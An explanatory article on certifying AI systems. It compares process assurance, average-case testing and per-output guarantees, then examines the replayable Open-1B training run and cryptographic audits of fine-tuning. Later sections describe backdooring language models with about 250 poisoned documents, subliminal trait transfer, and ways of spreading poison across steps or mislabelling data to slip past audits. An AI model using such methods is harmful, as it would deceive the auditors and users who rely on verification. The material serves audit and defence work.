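# Certifying how an AI model was trained versus guaranteeing its individual outputs

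## What can be certified: the training, the average behaviour or a single output

Certification is a procedure in which a third party gives written assurance that a product, process or service meets stated requirements. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) used this definition in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, a review of 217 research papers, and reported that no such procedure yet existed for software that learns its rules from data. Assurance is nevertheless in demand. The EU AI Act, for example, requires a conformity assessment for high-risk AI systems. Anyone certifying an AI system must first decide whether the assurance covers its training, its average behaviour or a single output.

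*Process assurance* is evidence that a developer built a model in a stated way, such as with given data, code, rewards and checks. A *population-level evaluation* measures a system's average behaviour over test cases, which shows how often it fails but not on which case. An *output guarantee* states that what the system produces in use has a given property, either with certainty or with some probability. The provider, which develops and supplies the system, holds the training records. The deployer, which uses the system in its own work, usually sees only questions and answers, so the kind of evidence a regulator chooses also determines who has to produce it.

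### How training produces a generative model

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers start with random weights and a very large collection of text, the pretraining data. The network takes in a stretch of that text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After training on trillions of tokens, the network can continue almost any text, from a medical leaflet to a crime novel, but it can't yet reliably answer questions.

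Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of example conversations. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader (a person, another model or a program) gives each one a score, called the reward, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Tambon and colleagues describe the learner as generating data continuously as it acts and receives feedback, so this stage has no fixed dataset. A full record of training therefore has to cover the grader and its scores as well as the text. Developers periodically save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that point in training.

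The weights normally stay fixed once the model is in use. The network computes probabilities for the next token, and the surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again until the answer ends. Any string of text is a valid input, so the same weights handle a question about ibuprofen, a request for a sonnet and a discharge letter in Portuguese. The weights contain no dosing rule that an inspector could look up and read. The software usually picks tokens partly at random, so the same question can get different answers.

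### One chatbot, three claims

Take a hospital that offers its patients a chatbot for questions about drug doses, built on a model from an outside provider.

The provider might say that it filtered unreliable medical pages out of the pretraining data, fine-tuned the model on answers that pharmacists wrote, and set the reward to penalise doses outside the national formulary. An auditor with access to the training records could confirm all of this. The hospital could then truthfully say that the model was trained this way, but not that tonight's answer about a toddler's fever medicine is right. *Certification and Assurance Cases*, a set of slides on safety arguments, gives a similar argument about medical devices as an example of a fallacy, namely that software is safe because it follows IEC 62304, a standard for the development process. The slides accept the parallel argument for electrical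 plugs, where a testing laboratory has certified that the plugs themselves conform to a standard.

A population-level evaluation needs much less access. The hospital can put a few thousand typical questions to the chatbot, have pharmacists mark the answers, and publish an error rate for questions of that kind. A patient still can't tell whether a particular answer is correct. *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for automated fact-checking (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), describes the same problem in systems that return only a verdict, where confident mistakes look exactly like correct answers.

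To guarantee individual outputs, the hospital could place a small program between the model and the patient that reads the dose in each answer and blocks anything above the formulary's maximum. The program needs no access to the model's weights or training records. If it reads doses correctly, the hospital can say that no answer with a dose above the maximum reached a patient. This claim is narrow, because a dose below the maximum can still be wrong. The approach is close to the recommendation in Bloomfield and Rushby's *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) to seek assurance for the "safe use of AI" in place of "safe AI".

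### The older dispute over software

Engineers had a version of this argument about ordinary software long before chatbots. *On Software Certification* (Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford, 2010) begins with the example of baby walkers. Regulators are very unlikely to study how a manufacturer develops its walkers; they publish tests and run them. The American standard included tests of the force that tips a walker when it stops against an abutment, and of the tipping moment when a child leans over. Moving tests were added because the static ones were useless for finding out whether a walker would go down a flight of stairs. For medical software, such as that in pacemakers, American guidance as of about 2008 instead described the kind of development process likely to produce good software, and gave few objective criteria for the software itself. Wassyng and colleagues object that this provides only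 a statistical guarantee across all the products of such processes, with no firm assurance about any individual patient's pacemaker.

The same example shows that product tests also have limits. Canada banned baby walkers outright, even though its health department could trust that they met their stated requirements. The department concluded that the problem was the idea of the product itself.

The best-known process-based standards are IEC 61508, for safety-related electronics in general, and DO-178C, for aircraft software. IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into integrity levels, and IEC's (2010) summary of its software part describes development techniques graded by the capability the function requires. According to AdaCore's *What is DO-178C?*, DO-178C, from 2011, kept the approach of its predecessor, DO-178B. Both standards set objectives for planning, reviewing, testing and documenting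 the software and leave the developer some freedom over how to meet them.

Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, compares such objectives with the failure rates that safety requires. No catastrophic failure should be expected in the entire operating life of an aircraft type. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, then each condition may occur at a rate of no more than roughly one in a billion per flight hour. Software that could cause such a failure is Level A and must meet 66 objectives. Level B software, for which the tolerable rate is a hundred times higher, must meet 65. Level A also requires more work by people independent of the development team. Brosgol and Comar (2010), in *DO-178C*, list 25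 objectives that require this independence at Level A and 14 at Level B. A hundredfold difference in tolerable risk therefore corresponds to one more objective and eleven more independent checks. Rushby calls this a conundrum, because the objectives all concern correctness, and nobody has explained how more evidence of correctness leads to a particular failure rate.

One proposed answer, which Rushby favours, is that the evidence raises the probability that the software is perfect, meaning it will never suffer a safety failure however long it runs. That may be reasonable to believe of a small flight-control program, but it does not help much with a language model, since hardly anyone would assign a meaningful probability to a chatbot never getting a dose wrong.

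Brosgol and Comar also collected arguments from the dispute over the aviation industry's revision of the standard. Gérard Ladier of Airbus had defended judging software by its development process because nobody can count the errors left in the finished product, and "You can't deliver clean water in a dirty pipe". Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer, answered that the link between a development process and the properties of the resulting system is too weak to justify any confidence. Rushby summarised the official position as "we'll show how hard we've tried".

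The standard's defenders could cite a good safety record. In 2011 Rushby wrote that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software error. But in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. The software did what its requirements specified, so checking it against them could not have caught the error. It is also unclear how much of the earlier record was due to the standard. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) suggests that much of the benefit may have come from the safety culture that the standard's strictures encouraged.

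The Council's position seems the most useful one to apply to AI. It concluded that rigorous process is essential for preserving the chain of evidence about a system but is not itself evidence that the system is dependable. Process records can show, for instance, that the software in the field is the same software that was analysed and tested. A hospital relying on an evaluation of last month's checkpoint needs to know that it is running that checkpoint.

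Evidence about the product can take a lot of work to produce. When Canadian regulators reviewed the Darlington nuclear station in the late 1980s, they asked for proofs that its shutdown software was correct. According to Wassyng and colleagues, the proofs for two shutdown systems filled more than twenty large binders. The station got its licence, but the regulator still ordered a complete redesign of the software to make it easier to maintain.

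Darlington's engineers could at least write down what the software had to do. With learned software, as Tambon and colleagues point out, the specification must also cover the data and the learning process, and most of the older standards no longer fit. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) fills part of the gap. It follows a component from its safety requirements through data, training and verification to deployment, with an explicit safety argument at each stage. It is mainly for supervised learning, where each training example comes with its correct answer, and a typical requirement is that a car 50 metres from a crossing shall identify the pedestrians on it. Open-ended conversation has no obvious equivalent of such a requirement. A draft third edition of IEC 61508, posted by the British standards body BSI,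 covers two classes of AI software, one of them only with extra requirements from a companion specification. The 61508 Association, on its *Standards Development* page, expects the finished edition in early 2027.

### What testing alone can support

If process says little about the product, the obvious alternative is to test the product a great deal. Suppose that each answer has the same probability *p* of containing a wrong dose. The chance that *n* independent answers are all free of error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, build their case on this binomial model. To turn a clean test into an upper bound, set that chance to 5% and solve:

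(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

With 3,000 trials and no failures, *p* is about 0.001, so the hospital can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.1% of answers contain a wrong dose. At any higher rate, 3,000 trials without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. A service that handles a million questions a day could meet that bound and still give nearly a thousand wrong doses daily. Claiming a rate below one in a million at the same confidence takes about three million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million if one fails.

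Three million answers are easy to generate but slow to grade. A pharmacist who spends five minutes on each answer can grade 3,000 in 250 hours, while three million would take 250,000 hours, or well over a century of full-time work. An automatic grader is faster, but if it makes the same error as the model about some drug, it will pass the same wrong dose every time and record no failures.

Aircraft systems would need far longer tests. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight has a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours, so Butler and Finelli's test has an expected duration of over a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with ten thousand. They also tried fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement, but with debugging data from six programs, this still required between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood, in *The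 Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise describes the levels of reliability that can be justified scientifically as "relatively modest". Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, apply the same point to AI, arguing that testing alone is insufficient where the stakes require very high confidence.

Even the modest bound holds only if the test questions resemble what patients will ask. A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only on a particular trigger, and the bound gives no protection against it if the trigger never occurs in the test. A new round of fine-tuning also produces different weights, so, strictly, the count starts again at zero.

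### How strong is an output guarantee?

Output guarantees look alike from outside, because each comes attached to an individual answer. They differ a great deal in strength.

The strongest guarantee is certainty relative to a specification, a precise, machine-readable statement of what counts as correct, such as a rule that no answer recommends more than 4 grams of paracetamol in 24 hours to an adult. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that something satisfies its specification, can give this certainty for every answer that passes the check. The guarantee covers only what the specification states, so an answer that passes may still recommend too much for a patient with liver disease. Before the proof, a person or program must also translate the chatbot's prose into a formula. If that translation is wrong, the result is what Kekatos and colleagues call a "confidently wrong certificate",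 which they consider worse than none because it survives scrutiny that a bare prediction would not. They cite VeriFin, a system that checks financial claims against filed data. It accepted none of 600 incorrect test claims, while rival systems accepted between 6 and 92. By the formula above, no failures in 600 trials supports an upper bound of about 0.5% on the failure rate. The solver's logic may be certain, but the failure rate of the whole process, including the translation, can only be estimated by testing.

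A probabilistic guarantee does not provide certainty, and whoever gives one must specify what its probability is averaged over. A marginal guarantee holds on average over all cases together. A conditional guarantee holds for a particular kind of case or a single input, for example that at most 5% of answers about children's doses are wrong.

A marginal guarantee, which limits the average error rate over all questions, can hold even when the error rate for one group of questions is much higher. Suppose the chatbot answers 9,000 questions about adults and gets 90 wrong (1%), and answers 1,000 about children and gets 410 wrong (41%). That makes 500 errors in 10,000 answers, so a marginal guarantee of at most 5% holds, but a parent who asks about a child has a 41% chance of getting a wrong answer.

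Many guarantees that their makers describe as "per-output" are marginal, meaning that they hold on average over many cases. The usual example is conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses cases with known answers to set a threshold for new ones. The method applies the threshold to each answer separately, so the user sees a decision about that answer, but the stated probability describes the long run of cases. It holds only while new cases resemble those used to set the threshold. Kekatos and colleagues identify a shift in the kind of cases as the method's characteristic failure. For the hospital, even a new drug on the market could cause such a shift.

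Conditional guarantees require separate checked examples for each kind of case. Fifty-nine checked answers without an error are enough to bound the error rate at 5% with 95% confidence. A formulary of 400 drugs with five age bands has 2,000 combinations, so the hospital would need 118,000 checked answers, all without an error, to state that bound for each combination. Even then, the bound for toddlers on ibuprofen would apply to the group as a whole and would not guarantee the answer for a particular toddler whose kidneys are failing.

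## Open-1B: a training run that outsiders can replay step by step

The most direct way to check how a developer trained a model is to repeat the training and compare the weights. In September 2026 the company Gensyn released Open-1B, a small language model whose training outsiders can repeat one step at a time and match bit for bit. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe it as the first "fully auditable" open-source language model. Gensyn published the final weights, the full pretraining dataset, the training code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a program for replaying individual steps.

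Gensyn has a commercial reason to make exact replay look valuable. Its network is a market where people rent computing power from strangers, and according to Gensyn's *Verde*, such a market needs a way to verify the work of untrusted suppliers. *Introducing REE*, by Ortega, Decker and Boneville, presents another Gensyn product, which issues a receipt with a model's output so that someone else can reproduce it. Anyone can download the files, though, and test whether exact replay works.

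### Why a published recipe gives different weights

At each training step, the software takes a batch of text and calculates the gradient, a list with one number per weight that indicates how to adjust that weight. In practice, people who follow the same published recipe of data, code and settings do not all end up with the same weights, because computers round numbers during the calculations.

Computers usually store these numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

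(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 → 100 + 0.4 → 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) → 100 + 0.8 → 101

In the first line, 100.4 rounds down to 100 both times. In the second, the two small numbers add up to enough to change the rounded result. Real hardware keeps more digits, so the discrepancy is tiny, but every matrix multiplication in a neural network contains long sums of this kind. A graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip used for most AI training, splits a sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combines the parts in a pattern that depends on the chip, while an ordinary processor adds from one end to the other. Each training step starts from the previous step's weights, so a difference in the last digit carries over into all later steps.

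Chips differ in other ways too. Some calculate *a* × *b* + *c* as one fused operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. With three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 comes to 0.0001 if the chip fuses the operations and to 0 if it first rounds the product to 1.02. Apple's GPUs treat subnormal numbers, which are extremely close to zero, as exactly zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. Random number generators also differ between platforms, so the same seed (the number that starts the generator) produces different initial weights.

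Most machine-learning software has a "deterministic mode", which makes a computation give the same result every time on the same machine. An auditor with a different machine needs the computation to give the same result on both machines.

### How Gensyn made the steps repeatable

Gensyn wrote a library called RepOps that performs each operation the same way on ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. It adds numbers in one fixed order, even where another order would be faster. It always rounds after multiplying and again after adding. Apple's chips discard subnormal numbers, so RepOps discards them on all the others. NVIDIA's software replaces division by a whole number with multiplication by its reciprocal, which can change the last bit, so RepOps training does the same on every chip.

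Gensyn used a counter-based generator for random numbers. An ordinary generator keeps an internal state that changes with each draw, so the result depends on which part of the chip draws first. A counter-based generator calculates the value at position *i* directly from the seed and *i*, so any machine can work out the millionth value without the 999,999 before it.

The auditor also needs the same text in the same order. In most training software, the order changes with the number of GPUs. Open-1B's software defines a single stream of text before dividing it among the GPUs. Random number generators with fixed seeds choose which source supplies the next document and shuffle the documents within each source. The software joins the documents and cuts them into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens, so that 4,096 tokens in each window have a next token to predict. It then assigns the windows to GPUs.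 Adding GPUs may change which one receives a given window, but each step still contains the same windows.

Finally, the software computes a hash at every step. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes completely if even one bit of the file changes. Open-1B's hashes cover the text, the weights, the gradients and the optimiser's internal state. The hashes were useful during training too. Engineering problems split the run into seven segments, and each restart from a checkpoint repeated some steps, so the team could compare the new hashes with the old ones.

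### The audit of a single step

For most of the run, a step used 1,152 windows spread over 48 GPUs, in six machines (nodes) of eight GPUs each. An auditor with a single machine does the work of all 48 in turn:

1. Load the weights and optimiser state from a published checkpoint and regenerate the windows for the step.
2. Go through the 48 GPUs in order. For each, calculate the gradients for its six small batches of four windows and add them up.
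3. Within each node, add the eight GPUs' totals from first to last.
4. Combine the six nodes' totals in the order the cluster used, ((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + (5 + 6). Adding them straight from 1 to 6 could change the last bits.
5. Update the weights, hash the result and compare it with the published hash.

If the hashes match, the auditor knows that this step followed the declared recipe on the declared text. During training, one eight-GPU node processed about 42,000 tokens a second without hashing. At an eighth of that speed, a single GPU of the same type would take about 15 minutes to replay a step of 4.7 million tokens, and nearly two and a half years to replay the whole run. A laptop would take much longer. A step between two checkpoints also takes longer to check, because the auditor must first replay the steps since the last checkpoint.

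Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose that many independent auditors each certify some of the steps. How much of the run they cover matters a great deal. The run had 80,957 steps. Suppose a dishonest developer altered just one of them, for instance by adding an undisclosed document. The later steps would give no sign of it, because they would start from the altered weights and then follow the recipe correctly. If an auditor replays 100 steps chosen at random, the chance that they include the altered one is

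100 / 80,957 ≈ 0.12%, or about 1 in 810.

Auditors would have to replay about 76,900 different steps to have a 95% chance of finding it. Anyone who relies on the collective result without replaying the run must also trust the other auditors' reports.

Outsiders must also trust RepOps, a proprietary library that both the training run and the audit use. A fault in the library would occur in both, and the hashes would still match.

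### What exact replay cost

Open-1B has 1.61 billion weights. Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens using 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The run took 29.5 days, of which 27.8 were spent training.

To measure how much reproducibility slows training, the team also wrote a version of the same model in PyTorch, the standard open-source library for neural networks, and optimised it for speed. On six nodes, the PyTorch version processed 1.14 million tokens a second, about five times as many as the reproducible version, which processed about 217,000. Neither figure includes hashing. In the released run, hashing took about six seconds per step and reduced the speed to about 169,000 tokens a second, so the auditable run was closer to seven times slower than the PyTorch version. In the same 27.8 days, the PyTorch version could have processed about 2.7 trillion tokens. Gensyn hopes to remove most of the slowdown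 from hashing by computing the hashes on the GPUs.

The team narrowed the gap by using 8-bit whole numbers for most of the multiplications. This was faster than reproducible 16-bit arithmetic, but it made the model worse. By the end of training, Open-1B's loss, a measure of prediction error, was about 0.2 higher than that of the 16-bit PyTorch version, which means it typically gave the correct next token about 18% less probability.

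Open-1B also scored lower than OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size trained on ten times as many tokens. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of standard benchmarks, against 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, and scored 30.0 on trivia questions, against 50.1. It did better on one set of science questions, scoring 36.2 against 26.1. Donaghy and colleagues attribute the overall deficit to the shorter training, because their slow software made longer training impractical. Neither model is close to good enough to advise a patient about drug doses.

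### Earlier methods accepted a near match

Researchers had looked for cheaper ways to verify training before Open-1B. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, wanted developers to be able to prove ownership of a stolen model, and to check work that they had outsourced to other people's computers. In their method, the developer keeps checkpoints at regular intervals and records which data it used in between. A verifier picks the intervals with the largest changes in the weights, retrains from the checkpoint at the start of each one and compares the result *W*′ with the recorded weights *W*. The verifier accepts the interval if

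distance(*W*′, *W*) ≤ *δ*

where *δ* is a tolerance for the rounding differences between machines. Jia and colleagues argue that faking such a record would take at least as much computation as honest training, because it is hard to run training backwards from a finished model.

The verifier saves computation by checking only some of the updates. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes this as a trade-off between computation and accuracy. If the verifier checks only the largest updates, a dishonest developer has an incentive to keep its alterations small. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), scaling such proofs to the largest models and defending them against deliberate attack are both unsolved problems.

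Proof-of-learning assumes a cheat who wants to avoid the expense of training. A regulator is more likely to worry about a developer that can afford to train but lies about the data. For that case, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed proof-of-training-data, which exploits the fact that models briefly memorise what they have just read. For a document *d* and a checkpoint *W*, they define

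memorisation(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out text − loss on *d*

The value should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on *d*, but not if the developer left *d* out and claimed to have used it. The verifier can run this test on 1% of the data with about 1.3% of the compute used for the original training, then retrain any suspicious segments. Choi and colleagues also make the data order depend on a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one document reshuffles all the data, so it is very hard to invent a second dataset afterwards that fits the same checkpoints.

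The memorisation test can't detect extra data, because the verifier doesn't know which documents to test. Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a small language model, by secretly adding 5% computer code to one segment of its training data. The memorisation test found nothing, but the weights had changed by a suspicious amount, and retraining the segment exposed the addition. The researchers acknowledge that a modest amount of data added to a few segments would escape detection, and that their method cannot yet spot backdoors.

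A backdoor needs very little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights and mixed poisoned documents into their pretraining data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. Further training on clean text weakened a similar backdoor only slowly.

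An alteration this small can easily hide within a tolerance meant for rounding errors. Exact replay has no tolerance, so a single undisclosed document changes the hash of its step. The auditor still has to replay the right step, though. If a developer hid 250 documents in 250 separate steps of a run like Open-1B, then 100 random replays would catch at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − 250/80,957)^100 ≈ 27%.

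Putting ten documents in each of 25 steps would reduce this to about 3%. Such packing probably has some limit. Souly and colleagues tested batches in which 10% to 50% of the text was poisoned, and found that attacks needed more poisoned documents in total when that share was higher. But ten documents would fill less than 1% of an Open-1B batch.

### Does the record show which biases a model may have?

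Donaghy and colleagues claim that their audit does more than detect undisclosed data. They write that it does not remove biases but allows an auditor "to be absolutely certain which biases may be present". This claim seems too strong.

The declared data can itself contain poisoned text. Souly and colleagues consider it practical for an attacker to plant text on the public web, and about 80% of Open-1B's data comes from web pages. Gensyn relied mostly on the filters that the makers of its source datasets had already applied. If one of those datasets contained 250 poisoned pages, the auditors could replay all 80,957 steps, every hash would match, and the model would still have a backdoor. Anyone could look for the pages, but the full dataset has 332 million documents. Reading each for one minute would take more than 600 years, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't search for it.

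Even someone who read all the training data could miss an influence on the model. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenters tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, so an auditor inspecting the remaining data would find only lists of numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on this data. When they ask the student about its favourite animal, it sometimes names cats far more often than before.

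The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, but it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction given before the user's question. They fine-tuned students on the outputs of a teacher with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that said the student was ChatGPT. These students mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of their answers under the same prompt, but in only 0.9% under a prompt that said they were Qwen. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the method worked in only one of four models and failed to transmit a more complex message, "AI is superior to humans". Other results suggest that the effect is real but conditional. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reproduces the cat preference in a model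 with 7 billion weights. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) also found that the effect was typically absent when they trained all the weights, but they could produce it with explicit penalties that constrained the training, so LoRA is not the only cause.

Gensyn trained all of Open-1B's weights, mostly on web text, so these experiments give little reason to suspect that this model has hidden preferences. But they do count against the general claim. A complete record of the wolf experiment would include every number sequence, the size of the add-on and the system prompt, which together determine the student's behaviour. The experimenters found by questioning the student that it talked about wolves under one prompt and hardly ever under another, which nobody would have predicted from that record.

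Some properties of a model are predictable from its recipe. Marin, an open project at the non-profit Open Athena, publishes its training runs as they happen. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reports that the loss of an earlier Marin model with 129 billion weights came within 1% of the team's prediction. But loss is an average over a very large amount of text, so a backdoor created by 250 documents or a wrong dose for one drug would hardly affect it.

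A replayable record is more useful for explaining behaviour after someone has noticed it. Researchers can return to a checkpoint, change the data and train again to see what difference the change makes. Souly and colleagues did something similar in their smaller experiments. They continued training a half-trained checkpoint of Pythia, an open family of models, with poisoned batches. They could do this because Pythia's developers had published the code, the checkpoints and the optimiser's state.

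### Who could obtain this assurance

Anyone can audit Open-1B's training without Gensyn's permission, using a program that runs on ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple computers. After replaying one step, an auditor could truthfully say that it followed the declared recipe. If trustworthy auditors covered every step, a regulator or a hospital could say that the released weights came from the declared text and code, with nothing added, but not that the text was free of poison or that the model's answers were correct.

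The assurance also ends with pretraining. A hospital would need to fine-tune the model to answer questions, and the evidence would not cover the fine-tuned model unless that step was reproducible too. Reinforcement learning is harder to cover because it has no fixed dataset. Choi and colleagues exclude it from their method for this reason, although an auditor could still inspect a sample of the training episodes. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a small advance, a reinforcement learning run on a model with 1.7 billion weights in which the software that generated the answers and the software that trained on them gave identical results, bit for bit. This removes one source of discrepancy but does not show that an outsider with different hardware could repeat the run.

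The closest project to Open-1B at a much larger scale is Marin's latest model, which has 535 billion weights and uses 23 billion of them for any given token. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) calls this the largest open and live training run in history. The plan was to train on 18 trillion tokens and finish pretraining on 1 December 2026. The project publishes its code, data recipe and checkpoints, and predicted the model's score on a standard benchmark before training finished. Outsiders can therefore see how the team is training the model, but Donaghy and colleagues include Marin among the open projects whose runs nobody can reproduce exactly. Computation is usually estimated as proportional to the number of active weights times the number of tokens, and by that estimate the run needs more than 600 times as much as Open-1B. A fivefold slowdown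 would extend a three-month run to more than a year.

Outsiders can't replay the training of closed models because they have neither the weights nor the data. A regulator with the legal power to demand both could use a method like that of Choi and colleagues, at a small fraction of the training cost. It would need hardware that can repeat parts of the run, and it would have to protect the developer's secrets, unless the developer could supply a proof that revealed neither weights nor data. The method might still miss a few hundred poisoned documents.

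## Closed models: proving facts about training and serving without publishing the weights

A developer that keeps its weights and training data secret can still give outsiders some evidence about them. It can use cryptography to publish a fingerprint of a secret file and later prove facts about the file without showing it. Researchers have applied this to fine-tuning, test scores and the answers a model gives in use. Their systems differ in what they prove and in how much the person checking sees.

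### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

To make a commitment, the developer joins the file *m* to a long random number *r*, hashes the two together and publishes the result:

*c* = hash(*m*, *r*)

The developer can't swap in a different file later, because nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. Outsiders can't work out the file from *c* either. Without the random number, someone who suspected the file contained a certain document could hash likely versions of the file and look for a match.

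A dataset needs a commitment that the developer can open one document at a time. The developer can make one with a Merkle tree, built by hashing every document and then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until a single hash remains. To show that a document belongs to the dataset, the developer reveals it along with one neighbouring hash per level. For Open-1B's 332 million documents, that would be 29 hashes.

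A zero-knowledge proof shows that a committed file meets a stated condition and reveals nothing else about the file. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) requires four properties of such a proof. An honest developer can always produce a valid proof, and a dishonest one has a negligible chance of getting a false claim accepted. The checker learns only that the claim is true, and checking takes much less work than the original computation.

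Running a neural network mostly means computing long sums of products, and many proof systems check such sums with a protocol called sumcheck. Suppose a developer claims that the four values of *g*(*x*, *y*) = 1 + 2*x* + 3*xy*, with *x* and *y* each 0 or 1, add up to 11.

1. The developer adds up the two values of *y*, leaves *x* open and sends the result, 7*x* + 2. The checker tries *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 and gets 2 + 9 = 11, as claimed.
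2. The checker picks a random number, say *x* = 5, which gives 7 × 5 + 2 = 37. The developer sends *g*(5, *y*) = 15*y* + 11. The checker tries *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 and gets 11 + 26 = 37.
3. The checker picks another random number, say *y* = 4, which gives 15 × 4 + 11 = 71, and confirms that *g*(5, 4) is also 71.

A developer who claimed a total of 12 would have to send a false line in step 1, such as 8*x* + 2. The false line meets the true one in at most one point, so unless the checker picks that point, the developer must defend another false claim in the next step. Liang and colleagues draw the random numbers from about 2^255 possibilities. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. At the end, the checker needs only one value of *g*, which the developer proves is consistent with its commitment to the weights. Random masks keep the earlier messages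 from revealing the weights.

### Checking an outsourced fine-tuning job

Developers could in principle prove a whole training run this way, but it would take far too long. Kaizen, a system that does this for small networks, takes 882 seconds to prove each training step of an image classifier with 10 million weights, according to Liang and colleagues. At that rate, proving a run with as many steps as Open-1B's would take more than two years, even though the classifier is about 160 times smaller than Open-1B. Fine-tuning is a more realistic target because it is shorter and often trains only a small LoRA add-on.

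Suppose the hospital pays a company to fine-tune a model on its pharmacists' answers. The company could skip some of the work and invent plausible records. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes an audit for this situation. The company commits to a record of every step, saves regular checkpoints and seals the record with a final hash. The auditor picks steps at random only after the record is sealed, then loads the checkpoint before each one and repeats the training up to that step. The results must match bit for bit, as with Open-1B, but here the auditor needs the same type of GPU and the same software.

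To test the audit, the researchers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights for 100 steps and planted three faults: a false loss at step 19, a false report of the size of the weight change at step 35, and a skipped update at step 51. The auditor drew ten steps at random, accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, step 35, because the recorded size of the change was zero and the replay produced 0.085. The audit stopped before reaching step 51, but separate checks aimed at the other two faults rejected both. The random audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training.

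A single successful audit is weak evidence about detection rates. If the auditor draws 10 of 200 steps at random, the chance of drawing at least one bad step is 5% when the run contains one, 23% when it contains five and 41% when it contains ten. To try to improve these odds, ReplayAudit draws more often from steps with unusual losses or weight changes. In runs of 200 steps, the most unusual 15% of steps contained 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate, but only 1 of 15 skipped updates.

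Xia and colleagues then measured how long an audit would need for a 90% chance of hitting a bad step. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, the targeted draw reduced the time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates, but increased it by 38% for skipped updates. Skipped work is presumably what a cost-cutting company would want to hide, so the slowdown matters more than the speedups. The researchers also set the number of draws using their knowledge of where the faults were, which a real auditor would not have.

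In ReplayAudit, the auditor sees the model, the checkpoints and the training batches, so these are secret only from the public. That may be acceptable to a hospital that supplied the data itself. After a clean audit, the hospital could say that the checked steps followed the agreed recipe. The audit would not reveal harmful examples in the agreed data.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that hides the training data from the auditor as well. Before training, the company commits to the starting weights, the dataset and a manifest that lists the data sources, licences, training settings and any limits on particular kinds of data. Each training step comes with a zero-knowledge proof that the batch came from the committed dataset and that the update followed the manifest. The software combines these into one proof of about 4 megabytes, which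 a laptop can check in under 200 milliseconds. In one simulation, the manifest limited medical examples to 5% of each pass through the data, and an auditor confirmed the limit without seeing any examples. The proof failed when the researchers secretly changed the learning rate.

But the limit applies only to examples tagged "medical". If the company tags a medical document as general before committing to the dataset, the document counts towards the wrong limit and every proof still passes. Someone with access to the documents has to check the tags.

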